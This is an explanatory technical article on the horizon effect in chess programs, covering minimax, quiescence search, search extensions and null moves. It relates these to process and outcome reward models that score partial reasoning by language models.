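# Horizon effects in value models that score partial reasoning or generation

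## Search, value functions and process reward models

The horizon effect is an error that a game-playing program makes when it stops analyzing a line of play just before something decisive happens. Its score for the line leaves that event out, so it picks a wrong move. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named the effect and traced it to the interaction between the scoring function and the rule for ending the search. Language models that reason in steps raise a comparable problem, because developers often have a second model grade an answer before it is complete. Calling this a horizon effect is an analogy, not established usage.

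Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), gives a very simple chess example of the horizon effect. White is behind by a rook and can capture a black rook with the queen. The piece count is level right after the capture, so a program that looks one move ahead takes the rook. Black then captures the queen and wins.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) includes a math solution in which a model trained to check each step accepted a faulty one. In the problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one of each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution, written by a version of GPT-4, correctly counts 5 × 6 = 30 possible exchanges and notes that the bags match only if both balls have the same color.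 It then counts five ways for this to happen, one for each color, and gets a probability of 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the right color to choose from, so there are ten ways and the correct answer is 1/3.

In both cases, an unfinished line of play or reasoning gets a good score while heading for a bad result. But the chess program stops searching before it reaches Black's recapture, whereas the counting error is already in the written reasoning, where a better checker could catch it.

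### Game trees and minimax

A chess program represents the possible futures of a game as a tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move is a branch to a new position with branches of its own. One move by one player is a *ply*, so White's move and Black's reply make two ply. A path ends in a leaf when the game is over, and the rules determine the result.

*Minimax* is the standard rule for choosing a move in such a tree. All scores are from White's side, so the program works up from the bottom of the tree, picking the move with the highest score on White's turns and the lowest on Black's. Suppose that White can choose only between Berliner's queen capture and a harmless king move, and that the pieces have their usual values (nine points for a queen, five for a rook, one for a pawn).

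| White's move | Black's reply | Material balance for White |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes rook | Takes the queen | −9 |
| Queen takes rook | Anything else | 0 |
| King move | Sound reply | −5 |
| King move | Blunders a pawn | −4 |

Black chooses the lower number in each pair, so the capture is worth min(−9, 0) = −9 and the king move is worth min(−5, −4) = −5. White chooses the larger of these values and moves the king. A program that stops after one ply compares the counts directly after White's move, which are 0 for the capture and −5 for the king move, so it captures the rook.

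Written out, with $e(s)$ for the score of position $s$ at the cut-off, $s_a$ for the position after move $a$, and $d$ for the number of ply left to search:

$$V_0(s) = e(s), \qquad V_d(s) = \begin{cases} \max_a V_{d-1}(s_a) & \text{if White is to move} \\ \min_a V_{d-1}(s_a) & \text{if Black is to move} \end{cases}$$

A position in which the game is over keeps its true result at any depth.

A program that could run minimax to the end of every game would never need $e(s)$, but the tree grows too fast for that. If a program considers ten moves in every position, it has 100,000 lines to examine at five ply, which was roughly the depth the best programs could reach when Berliner wrote. He contrasted this with a mating attack that a former world champion had found while playing twenty games at once. The attack begins with a queen sacrifice that takes 19 ply to justify, or 10<sup>19</sup> lines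 at ten moves per position. Faster machines and better pruning let a program search deeper, but its depth is still limited.

At the limit, the program must score a position that is not yet won, lost or drawn. It uses a *static evaluation*, a score computed from that position alone, without looking at further moves. The piece count above is a crude static evaluation, and better ones also account for features such as control of open files or a knight on a strong central square. Such scores are reasonably safe in a *quiescent*, or quiet, position, where the score is unlikely to change sharply in the next few moves, but the position after the queen capture is not quiet.

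### A written answer as a path in a tree

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at nearly every point it could continue in many ways. All the texts it could write in response to a question therefore also form a tree. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of reasoning methods on this tree. The inner nodes are *prefixes*, meaning the question plus whatever the model has written so far, and the leaves are finished answers.

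Single tokens are very small branches, so researchers often work with whole steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) treat each line of a solution as one action. A reasoning step then corresponds to a move in a game, and a prefix corresponds to a position. In the ball problem, the prefix that ends with the remark about matching colors is a sound position, and the next line, which gives a count of five, is the losing move.

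The tree of answers has no opponent, so nothing in it corresponds to Black choosing the move with the minimum value. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the "environment" in this kind of search is the growing text, and that adding a given step to a given prefix always produces the same new prefix. The uncertainty comes from the model, which picks its next words partly at random, so the natural summary of a prefix is an average over its continuations rather than the worst case.

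The two kinds of search also differ at the leaves of the tree. The rules of chess determine who won a finished game, but a new mathematics problem has no answer key outside of training and testing, so a model may have to judge even a complete solution.

### Scores for finished and unfinished answers

A *value function* gives the expected final result from a given state if a stated player or model continues from there. For a prefix $z$ of an answer to question $x$, Hariri and colleagues define it as

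$$Q_\rho(z) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim q_\rho(\cdot \mid x, z)}\left[U_x(Y)\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the procedure that continues the text, $q_\rho$ is the distribution of finished answers it produces, $Y$ is one such answer, and $U_x(Y)$ is its worth, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GPT-4 solved the ball problem in 18.5% of its attempts, so for that model the value of the question alone is about 0.185. After the false count, the value drops to the chance that the model corrects its mistake. The same two prefixes would have different values for a stronger model.

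A *rollout* is a sampled continuation from a prefix to the end of the solution, and the average result of several rollouts estimates the prefix's value. If 4 of 16 rollouts reach the right answer, the estimate is 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.11. The method requires checkable answers, and each rollout requires generating the rest of the solution.

An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns to score finished answers. Lightman and colleagues sampled solutions, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained an ORM to predict the mark. A solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning is still marked right.

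A *process reward model* (PRM) gives a score after each step of a reasoning chain. To rank whole solutions, the user has to combine these scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, so a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.405. Depending on the PRM, a step score represents either the correctness of the work so far or the chance of ending at the right answer.

The distinction between ORMs and PRMs took shape in 2022, when Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of supervision, on grade-school word problems. Their annotators marked the first major mistake in each model-written solution, meaning a step that contained incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Earlier steps counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect, which yielded 9,856 labels from 1,560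 solutions. Six months later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to MATH, a much harder problem set, and released PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labels on that scale are expensive, and later groups, as *PRO-Step* (2026) recounts, produced them automatically from rollouts, while some built PRMs that write out a rationale before giving a verdict. By the time of *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), researchers had settled into a loop of generating step labels, training a PRM, using it in search or reinforcement learning, and gathering better data from the results.

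### Using the scores to choose an answer

*Best-of-N* samples N complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues used it to compare their reward models, with up to 1,860 solutions for each problem. It discards no answer until all of them are complete, so a misleading score partway through a solution can affect the choice only through the final ranking.

*Beam search* extends several prefixes step by step and keeps only the highest-scoring ones each time. With two prefixes and three continuations of each, it scores six candidates in a round and drops four. Uesato and colleagues kept only one prefix in one of their training procedures. At each step the language model proposed 96 candidates, and it continued from the one the PRM scored highest. Hariri and colleagues point out that if a search prunes every prefix that leads to a correct answer, no later computation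 can recover that answer. A PRM used this way is like static evaluation in a depth-limited chess search, since it scores an unfinished line and the program acts on the score.

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) builds its tree gradually and spends more effort on the branches that have done well so far. Each round has four stages:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the root, the program follows promising branches down to the edge of the tree it has built.
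2. **Expansion.** It adds one or more new nodes there.
3. **Evaluation.** It scores a new node with a rollout or a learned value function.
4. **Backup.** It passes the result back up the path and updates the average score and visit count of every branch along the way.

The selection stage has to balance branches with good averages against branches that the program has barely tried. A common rule, UCT, picks the action $a$ at node $z$ with the largest value of

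$$Q(z,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(z)}{n(z,a)}}$$

where $Q(z,a)$ is the average result so far, $n(z)$ and $n(z,a)$ are the visits to the node and to that action, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus for rarely tried actions. Suppose that one step has averaged 0.6 over ten visits and another 0.5 over two, with $c = 1$. The first scores about 1.10 and the second about 1.61, so the program tries the second again. The bonus of a neglected branch keeps growing as its rivals collect visits. A poor early score therefore delays a branch in MCTS, where in beam search it can eliminate the branch for good.

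### The horizon effect and the curse of horizon

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, has a different problem called the *curse of horizon*, in which small errors or statistical noise grow with the length of a sequence. Researchers have applied the phrase to several versions of this problem. The horizon in reinforcement learning is usually the number of steps in a task, whereas in chess programming it is the depth at which the search stops.

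An older use of "horizon" concerns judging one policy (a rule for choosing actions) from records of another policy's behavior. Importance sampling does this by giving each recorded run a weight that contains a factor for every step. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) studies the high variance that such estimates can have in long tasks.

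Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, use the phrase for errors in learned values. Temporal-difference learning trains the estimate for one state partly on the estimate for a later state, so errors pass back from later states to earlier ones and accumulate. They test this on a "combination lock", a row of up to 4,096 states. Each state has one right action, and any wrong action sends the program back to the start. If the learner passes values back one state at a time, the estimate for the first state depends on a chain of thousands of other estimates, but if it passes them back 64 states at a time, the chain has about 64 links.

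In the simplest horizon effect, a policy with a fixed error rate per step succeeds less often on longer tasks. If each step fails independently 1% of the time and any failure is fatal, a 10-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a 100-step task about 37%. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) describes this effect as background and adds an "informational" curse, in which distant goals give a learner less information about what to do now.

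The horizon effect does not require accumulated errors of this kind. The piece count was correct for the board it described, and one more ply of search would have revealed the recapture that loses White's queen. Under the curse of horizon, each further step adds another opportunity for error. A single system can have both problems, because a value model with accumulated errors may also supply the scores where a search is cut off. But evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, a PRM may rank long solutions less accurately than short ones only because small errors multiply over more steps.

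## How a depth limit misleads a chess program

Berliner traced the error behind the queen capture to two features shared by every chess program he knew of. The search stops at an artificial point, before the rules have ended the game, and the program computes every term of its static evaluation at that point. Anything the evaluation cannot detect there is left out of the score. The error requires both features. Even without a deeper search, the program would have kept its queen if its evaluation had checked for winning captures and accounted for whose turn it was.

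One of Berliner's endgames shows how a better evaluation can sometimes replace search. White has a single pawn that Black cannot stop from becoming a queen, while Black has three pawns that are unobstructed but far from promotion. Berliner was sure that any program of the time, playing Black, would refuse a draw, because three such pawns count for more than one. Comparing how far the White pawn and the Black king are from the promotion square would correct the score without any search. But if Black's pawns were three squares further forward, they might promote first, and the program would have to search the moves of the race.

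By the early 1970s, programs had a partial remedy for errors like the queen capture. When the regular search reached its depth limit, they ran a narrower *quiescence search*, usually over captures only, before scoring the position. Because the two searches follow different rules about which moves to consider, reordering moves can shift a problem from the regular search, which would expose it, into the quiescence search, which may not. The program plays the highest-scoring line, so it will choose one with such an error whenever the error is large enough and in the program's favor. Unlike random scoring errors, which would spoil a move now and then, this process steers the program toward positions that its evaluation overrates.

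### Delaying a loss

Berliner used the term *negative horizon effect* mainly for moves that put off an unavoidable loss without preventing it. In his main example, a program searches three ply and then tries captures. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, gives the moves in modern notation, in which a letter stands for the column of a square and a number for its row. White has a bishop on a4, and a Black pawn is attacking it. The bishop can retreat to b3, but a second Black pawn can then advance to c4 and trap it there. The game continues as follows:

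1. The program first examines the retreat to b3. Black replies with the pawn to c4, White makes any third move, and the capture search shows that Black wins the bishop.
2. It then examines a pawn push to e5, which attacks a Black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight in return, so Black does better to take the pawn. White's bishop then retreats to b3, and the three ply are used up. No capture wins the bishop at this point, and the advance to c4 is not a capture, so the line appears to cost only a pawn. The program pushes the pawn.
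3. Black takes the pawn, and the bishop is in as much trouble as before. The program now examines taking a Black bishop with its rook. Black recaptures, White's bishop retreats to b3, and the search again stops just before the advance to c4. Giving up a rook for a bishop scores better than losing a bishop for nothing, so the program does that too.
4. Black can now advance the pawn to c4 and win the bishop anyway.

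Berliner had seen programs continue this way for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind, but he gives no count of how often it happened.

A simpler, invented position shows why each sacrifice looks like a gain. Material is level, and Black is about to take a White bishop that cannot escape. White can delay this with either of two checks. In the first, White moves a pawn, and Black must take it. In the second, a White rook captures a Black bishop, and Black must take the rook. The program searches two ply and counts the pieces, without a capture search. A pawn is worth one point, a bishop three and a rook five.

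| White's turn | White's move | Black's reply | Score at the cut-off | Score after the bishop falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Quiet move | Takes the bishop | −3 | −3 |
| First | Pawn check | Takes the pawn | −1 | −4 |
| First | Rook takes bishop | Takes the rook | −2 | −5 |
| Second | Quiet move | Takes the bishop | −4 | −4 |
| Second | Rook takes bishop | Takes the rook | −3 | −6 |
| Third | Quiet move | Takes the bishop | −6 | −6 |

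On the first turn, the program plays the pawn check because −1 is the highest score at the cut-off. On the second turn, it gives up the rook because −3 is better than −4. By the third turn, it has no checks left and loses the bishop. It ends up six points down, whereas a quiet move at the start would have left it three points down.

More generally, suppose that the unavoidable loss is worth $L$ and that the next delaying move costs $c_i$. Whatever the program has already sacrificed lowers the scores of all its options equally, so it only compares $c_i$ with $L$. It plays the delaying move whenever $c_i < L$, and after $k$ such moves it has lost

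$$L + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_k$$

Each sacrifice has to be smaller than the original loss, but their total does not.

Berliner named this behavior, but he credits earlier researchers with observing it. The oldest report he cites is from 1952, by Christopher Strachey, a schoolteacher who wrote a draughts (checkers) program for an early computer in Manchester. According to Link's *Programming ENTER*, the program counted three points for a king and one for an ordinary piece, and it usually looked only three moves ahead, counting both sides. When its opponent was about to promote a piece to a king, the program sacrificed all its own pieces. The point values help explain this, because a promotion gains the opponent two points, while a sacrifice loses the program only one. Captures are compulsory in draughts, so each sacrifice forces a reply and can delay the promotion.

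Strachey's machine was too slow to search much deeper. *A Checkered Past* (2019), a dissertation on early game-playing programs, puts the machine's speed at about ten moves per second. At that speed, with ten legal moves in each position, a three-ply search took about 100 seconds and a five-ply search would have taken 2.8 hours. Strachey instead used two depth settings, so that the program searched further if either of the last two moves had been a capture.

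Chess computers on sale in the early 1980s still made this kind of mistake. In one endgame that Friedel describes, Black can win easily by giving up a rook. Many programs of that time tried to save the rook and instead lost four pawns to the same bishop on four successive moves, which left a drawn position. Modern programs find a forced mate within a second or two.

Friedel also found how to provoke the error. In another endgame, his king could take a Black knight at once, but Black would then win with the remaining pawns, so he moved the king away. His opponent, a popular 1983 chess computer on a low setting, searched its winning king move and found that White could then return to attack the knight. It pushed a pawn to gain time, and White's bishop took the pawn. Two moves later it lost another pawn in the same way, and the game was drawn. Friedel explains that if his king had stayed next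 to the knight, the computer would have found too soon that the knight was lost and would have gone on to win. The trick worked only because the loss was near enough for the search to find but far enough away for a pawn move to delay it past the search's depth limit.

### Taking a gain too early

In the *positive horizon effect*, a program may take an advantage immediately when it could have had a better form of it later, or it may time its moves so that an advantage it cannot keep is still present in the position where the search stops. Berliner thought that earlier writers had largely overlooked this effect, and he gave three examples of it.

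In the first example, White would get a good score for a knight on e5, a central square. If the knight goes there directly, a Black pawn advances to d6 and drives it away, and a five-ply search finds this reply. The program therefore exchanges pawns and then rooks, which takes four ply, and the knight reaches e5 on the fifth. The search stops there, and no capture disturbs the knight. After the pawn exchange, the next search reaches two ply further and shows the mistake, but White cannot undo the exchange. Berliner's definition of the negative effect also includes making an unachievable result look achievable, so this example fits both of his categories.

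His second example involves an open file, a column without pawns that a rook can use to attack. White can open the file on the right edge of the board with a pawn exchange and then place a rook on it. A three-ply search ends at that point and credits White with control of the file. But Black's next move puts a rook at the other end, which removes most of the advantage. White should bring the rook over first, since Black can never prevent the pawn exchange. The program rejects this better plan because its search of that line includes Black's rook move, so the program scores the file as contested.

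Human players have a rule for such cases not to open a file until they are ready to use it. Berliner doubted that a programmer could easily write the rule into an evaluation, because even good players sometimes misjudge when they are ready.

In the third example, White has a pawn two steps from promotion. If the pawn advances at once, Black has to give up a knight for it, and White comes out two points ahead. White must then force checkmate with a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. If White first made two bishop moves, which Black cannot prevent, the pawn could become a queen. Black would keep the knight, but White would gain eight points. That plan is longer than the program's three-ply search, so the program advances the pawn at once and takes the two points.

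Berliner blamed the last two errors on missing knowledge rather than on the search. He wrote that even a five-ply search could not be expected to find the right plan for the pawn, and that the program lacked the knowledge that a gain it had found might be available in a better form.

### Searching two ply further

*The Greenblatt Chess Program* describes a program that Greenblatt, Eastlake and Crocker had been developing at MIT since November 1966. It was the first chess program to attract wide attention, and in tournaments against people it reached a rating just below the median player's. It also had the first remedy for delaying moves. Whenever the search found a new best line, the program extended that line by two ply to check whether the reason for preferring it still held. A group at Northwestern University adopted the same method.

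The extension works for the trapped bishop. Without it, the line with the pawn sacrifice ends when the bishop retreats to b3. Two more ply add Black's advance to c4 and a White reply, and the capture search then shows that the bishop is lost. White loses both a pawn and a bishop in this line, so the program rejects it.

But Berliner called the extension a stopgap, because two extra ply can only reveal whether a one-move threat remains. If Black needs two quiet moves to trap the bishop, the extended line can still end too soon. He thought programmers rarely noticed this limit because their programs played at a level where two-move threats were uncommon and other weaknesses mattered more.

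A second delaying move can also defeat the extension. Suppose White has two pawn checks in the invented position above, and no rook capture. The program searches two ply further after the first check, but the second check and the reply to it use up both. The line scores −2, which is better than the −3 for a quiet move, so the program gives up a pawn. On its next turn, the extension reaches the loss of the bishop, so the program keeps its other pawn, but it ends four points down instead of three.

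Searching every line two ply deeper has a similar weakness. With each increase, White needs one more delaying move to hide the loss, and the total material given up on these moves has to stay below the value of the bishop. Deeper search therefore makes such errors rarer, but a larger loss leaves room for more sacrifices, and a check or threat that gives up no material adds nothing to the total. Berliner also estimated that programs of his day needed about 20 times as long for every two ply they added.

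The extension helps less with gains taken too early. It could reveal that Black will drive the knight from e5, because that reply comes directly after the point where the search stopped. But it would not correct the premature pawn advance, because that line does win two points, and extending it does not reveal a different line that wins eight.

### Berliner's proposals

Berliner concluded that a chess program should have no arbitrary depth limit and should stop at a position only if every term in its evaluation is quiet. He considered an evaluation premature if a player could force a noticeable change in one term without a compensating change in another. A program that awards points for a knight on e5 would therefore have to check whether the knight can stay there, and one that subtracts points for a bishop shut in by its own pawns, whether the bishop can get out. Programs at the time made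 such checks only for material, and they usually considered captures but not checkmate threats or forks, in which one piece attacks two others.

To prevent delaying moves, he proposed using the same rules in the regular search and the quiescence search, so that a program could no longer hide a problem by moving it from one to the other. Alternatively, the program could keep a description of every loss it found and check for that loss again at the end of other lines. In the trapped-bishop example, it would record that the advance to c4 wins the bishop and test the same advance after the pawn sacrifice.

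For gains, he wanted the program to treat the advantage as a separate problem. If a pawn is certain to promote, the program should compare the ways of using that advantage before it uses it. Search might not be enough for this comparison, so the program would also need general chess knowledge, such as that White can attack the Black knight holding up the pawn.

Without a depth limit, the search has to come to an end by itself. If $P[i]$ is the probability that the program examines $i$ moves from a position, Berliner's condition is

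$$\sum_i i\,P[i] < 1$$

So each position leads, on average, to less than one further position. He also calculated what a search with a depth limit would require. In his experience, a master has to look at least 14 ply ahead about once a game. The more thorough evaluation he wanted would leave time for about 5,000 positions per search. To reach 14 ply, the effective number of moves examined at each position would have to stay below 1.9, since $1.9^{14}$ is already about 8,000. For the MIT and Northwestern programs, this number was between five and six.

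Berliner's own program, CAPS-II, brought this number down to between 1.5 and 3 and regularly searched up to ten ply deep, compared with five for the best programs of the time. But its search trees still grew with depth, so it did not achieve the natural stopping he wanted. It dealt only with winning and losing material, and he acknowledged that it did not play very good chess. It solved some deep problems but failed others that a shallow search of every move would have solved. He also accepted that any real program needs some limit on time or depth, though he expected the remaining errors to be far smaller. His examples strongly support his account of the problem, but CAPS-II provides only limited evidence that his solution works.

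Berliner had also argued in 1973 that programmers could not extend the leading programs of the day to master level. He was wrong, because faster computers made deep search much more effective than he had expected. *Computer Chess and Search*, a 1992 survey by Tony Marsland, describes how the developers of Cray Blitz, one of the strongest programs of the 1980s, stopped discarding moves early once they had a faster machine, because the time saved had often not been worth the risk of missing something. Programs played better, but the horizon effect remained. In a passage quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, Marsland still described moves that hide a loss by delaying it as "an unresolved defect of chess programs".

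## Quiescence search and selective extensions

The capture search that failed to save Berliner's bishop predates any working chess program. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing and his friend David Champernowne wrote rules for a chess machine that nobody had yet built. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) quotes Champernowne's recollection that the search continued through captures at least until no more were possible, and went further for checks and other forcing moves.

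Turing carried out the rules with pencil and paper, and mistakes were easy to make. In a 1952 game, he scored a rook move at +1.2 for White, but Black's bishop could then take a pawn. If White's queen recaptured, it would leave a White bishop unguarded for Black's queen to take. White would end up a pawn down.

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, also warned against counting pieces in the middle of an exchange. He described a "type A" strategy that examines every line to the same depth. With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking three moves ahead for each side takes about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes at one microsecond each. Some lines would still stop in the middle of an exchange.

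Shannon's "type B" strategy varies the depth instead. One function tests for signs of instability, such as a piece with more attackers than defenders or a piece attacked by a less valuable one. The program follows each line until these signs disappear, but for at least two moves and at most about ten. A second function selects the moves worth exploring, favoring checks, captures and attacks, and becomes stricter as the line gets longer. A speaker in the 1950 *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer* proposed a similar threshold that would also rise when the machine was short of time.

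### A capture search inside alpha-beta

Chess programs usually run minimax with *alpha-beta pruning*, which skips moves that cannot affect the final choice. Suppose the program has already found a move for White worth 0, and Black's first reply to another move leaves White at −8. The program can drop that other move because Black's remaining replies could only lower its value. Alpha is the score that the side to move can already get elsewhere, and beta is the score at which the opponent would avoid the position.

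If the program always happens to examine the best move first, a search of $D$ ply with $W$ moves in each position has to score only

$$W^{\lceil D/2 \rceil} + W^{\lfloor D/2 \rfloor} - 1$$

final positions, a result that *Computer Chess and Search* credits to Knuth and Moore. With 35 moves and six ply, that is 85,749 positions instead of about 1.8 billion.

In the following pseudocode, every score is from the viewpoint of the side to move, so the program reverses the score's sign after each move. When the normal search reaches its depth limit, it calls the quiescence search instead of returning a static evaluation.

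```
search(position, alpha, beta, depth):
    if the game is over: return its result
    if depth = 0: return quiesce(position, alpha, beta)
    best = -infinity
    for each legal move:
        score = -search(position after move, -beta, -max(alpha, best), depth - 1)
        best = max(best, score)
        if best >= beta: return best
    return best

quiesce(position, alpha, beta):
    if the side to move is in check:
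        if it has no legal move: return the score for checkmate
        best = -infinity
        moves = all legal moves
    else:
        best = evaluate(position)
        if best >= beta: return best
        moves = captures that do not lose material
    for each move in moves:
        score = -quiesce(position after move, -beta, -max(alpha, best))
        best = max(best, score)
        if best >= beta: return best
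    return best
```

The line `best = evaluate(position)` sets the *stand-pat* score, which is the score the side to move gets by making no capture. The term comes from poker, where a player who stands pat keeps the cards already dealt.

Suppose material is level and White's queen can take a pawn that another Black pawn defends. The normal search is one ply deep. It first tries a quiet king move, which scores 0 because Black then has nothing to capture. It then tries the queen capture, which puts White a pawn ahead. A static evaluation would return +1 here, but the quiescence search continues with Black to move. Black can stand pat at −1 or take the queen. If Black takes the queen, White has gained one point, lost nine, and has nothing left to capture, so White stands pat at −8. That is +8 for Black, who prefers it to −1. The queen capture therefore scores −8 for White, and the program moves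 the king. If no Black piece defended the pawn, Black would have to stand pat at −1, and the search would correctly score the capture at +1.

The stand-pat score is necessary because captures in chess are optional. If Black's only capture in a level position is to take a defended pawn with the queen, a search that considered only captures would treat this blunder as forced and score the position as eight points better for White than it is. A player in check must get out of it, so the program leaves out the stand-pat score and examines every legal reply.

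A search without a depth limit also has to end. Captures eventually run out because there are only 30 pieces besides the kings, but checks can go on forever, according to the UC Irvine course notes *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999). The engine outlined in *Quiescent Search* (2026) therefore tries checking moves only at the first ply of its quiescence search.

Even a search limited to captures can become very large, so programs skip most of them. Before searching a capture, the chess engine Crafty adds up what each side would win and lose if both kept recapturing on the target square, and it ignores the capture if the total is negative. This would rule out the queen's capture of a defended pawn. Another shortcut, *futility pruning*, skips a capture if the stand-pat score plus the value of the captured piece and a safety margin is still below alpha. Programs also tend to try captures of valuable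 pieces by less valuable ones first, because an early good result lets alpha-beta discard the rest.

### Where standing pat goes wrong

The stand-pat score rests on the assumption that the side to move has a quiet move that scores at least as well as the current evaluation. This holds in most positions because having the turn is an advantage. It fails in *zugzwang*, where every legal move makes the position worse.

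For example, suppose White has a king on f5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on d4 and a pawn on e5. The pawns block each other, and each king guards its own pawn and attacks the other pawn. Neither side can capture anything, so the quiescence search returns 0. But the side to move must leave its pawn unguarded, and then loses the pawn and the game.

Standing pat also fails when the side to move has two problems and time to solve only one. If a Black pawn attacks a White bishop and a White knight at once, White's stand-pat score counts both pieces as safe, but White can usually save only one. A threat of checkmate by a quiet queen move doesn't change the piece count either. *Computer Chess and Search* names forks and mate threats as particular weaknesses of the quiescence searches of its time.

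In other positions the assumption holds but the score is still too low, because a quiet move may lead to a much better position than the current evaluation indicates. Berliner gives an endgame in which White can win by walking the king around the edge of the board to attack two unguarded Black pawns. A five-ply search does not reach the first gain, so the programs of his day would move the king to the most central square available and then have to move it back. Berliner suggested finding the plan by moving White's king several times in a row, ignoring Black's replies, to see whether it had a path to the pawns.

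The trapped bishop combines both kinds of error. After White sacrifices a pawn and the bishop retreats, Black is a pawn ahead and has no capture that wins more, so Black stands pat at +1, although the quiet pawn advance would win the bishop. One more ply of normal search would include the advance, but White could then stand pat as though the bishop could escape, so Greenblatt's extension needs its second ply. Neither adding checks to the quiescence search nor calculating exchanges more accurately would help.

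### Extending forced lines

Programmers responded by letting the normal search go deeper along certain lines. The simplest rule is a *check extension*, which adds one ply of depth whenever a move gives check. In the pseudocode, the depth passed on becomes `depth - 1 + extension`. The UC Irvine notes give two reasons to extend after checks and captures. Recent activity may mean more is coming, and the moves already played may have been delaying moves that used up the search depth.

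With a check extension, a delaying check and its reply together use one ply of search depth instead of two. This makes it harder for delaying checks to hide a loss, but they still can. In the invented position where White can delay the loss of a bishop with two pawn checks, a two-ply search with check extensions runs out of depth after both checks and both forced replies, so the program still gives up a pawn, as it did with Greenblatt's extension.

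If the program also extends the search after a forced reply, the two pawn checks use up no depth, which leaves two ply for a quiet White move and the capture of the bishop. The program now calculates that White loses three points with a quiet move, four with one check and five with two, so it makes the quiet move. Delaying moves can still hide the loss if they leave the opponent a real choice of reply.

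*Singular extensions* apply the same idea to positions where a player has several legal moves but only one good one. Thomas Anantharaman, Murray Campbell and Feng-hsiung Hsu introduced them in 1988. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions*, the idea goes back to a game between Bebe, a program on special hardware, and another program. Neither program's search showed who was ahead until they had played through a forced line, when both showed that Bebe was lost. Tony Scherzer, one of Bebe's developers, said afterwards that selective extensions had replaced the old idea of selective pruning.

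To find out whether a move is singular, the program compares it with its alternatives. Suppose the best move scores 2.0 and the chosen margin is 1.0. The program searches the other moves to a smaller depth and checks only whether any of them reaches 1.0, which takes less computation than finding their exact scores. If none does, the best move is singular, and the program searches it again one ply deeper. An error in a singular move's score is especially harmful because there is no other move of similar value to fall back on.

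All of this takes time that the program could spend on searching every line more deeply. Beal and Smith (1995) tested several extension rules, alone and in combination, on a fixed set of positions and compared how many positions the program examined. Singular extensions helped a lot when added to a fixed-depth search, but made matters worse in a search that already used check extensions, recapture extensions and null moves (described below). This is probably because replies to checks and recaptures are often singular moves, so the extensions overlap and the program spends time on tests that add little information. The experiment used test positions rather than whole games, so it did not measure the effect on playing strength.

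Measuring that effect takes many games. Anantharaman (1991) considered an estimate precise enough if it was within 20 rating points at 95% confidence. The standard rating formula implies that this takes about 1,200 games per comparison for two evenly matched programs that never draw. In a companion article, Anantharaman used a statistical measure of performance, instead of playing that many games, to evaluate a list of extension rules in Deep Thought, the program that had won the 1989 world computer championship.

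### Passing to find a threat

A *null move* is a pass, which the rules of chess do not allow, but a program can use one in its search to find out what the opponent is threatening. In the trapped-bishop line, just after Black's pawn advances, White's stand-pat score is −1 because the bishop is still on the board. If White passes and Black captures the bishop, the score drops to about −4. The drop shows that Black has a threat and that White's stand-pat score is not safe to use.

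The lower score is not safe to use either, because White may have a good defense. The score drops by the same amount whether an attacked bishop is trapped or can move to a free square. It is therefore sensible to search White's real moves for another ply or two. The test also detects only threats that Black can carry out within the search that follows the pass. It would miss a plan that requires three quiet moves, as would Greenblatt's two-ply extension.

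Programs more often use the null move to save time. If a player can pass and a shallower search still gives a score of at least beta, an actual move almost certainly would too, and the program abandons the line. The shallower search usually leaves out two or three ply. With 35 moves per position and ideal move ordering, leaving out two ply cuts the work to about one thirty-fifth. This method fails in zugzwang for the same reason standing pat does, so programs commonly switch it off when a player is in check or has only a king and pawns left.

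In 1991 Marsland advised against most methods of discarding moves early, but thought the null move might be valuable. Later results supported that exception. According to *Optimizing Selective Search in Chess* (2010), null-move pruning ended the dominance of programs that searched every move to the same depth, and programs that discarded moves early won every world computer championship from 1992 until at least when the paper was written. These programs used the time they saved to search other lines more deeply. They also had many other improvements, so their victories do not show how much the null move contributed.

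### Would more depth be enough?

Good evidence also supported plain depth. In the playoff of the 1980 world computer championship, Belle, which had special hardware for fast search, convincingly beat the selective program Chaos. Marsland took this as perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search could more than make up for missing knowledge.

Marsland gives a position in which Black can block a bishop's attack on the queen with four pawns, one after another. Even an eight-ply search may score the position as if Black had saved the queen by giving up four pawns.

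A more basic objection came from attempts to explain why deep search works. Around 1980, several researchers found simple mathematical models in which searching deeper produced worse decisions, a result known as *search pathology*. *The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999) recounts this work. Dana Nau proved that deeper search makes evaluations worse in an infinite class of game trees, and later described a game in which it led to worse play even with a sensible evaluation function. Judea Pearl concluded that, under simple assumptions, a program could preserve the quality of its evaluations only by combining them as probabilities instead of taking the highest or lowest value.

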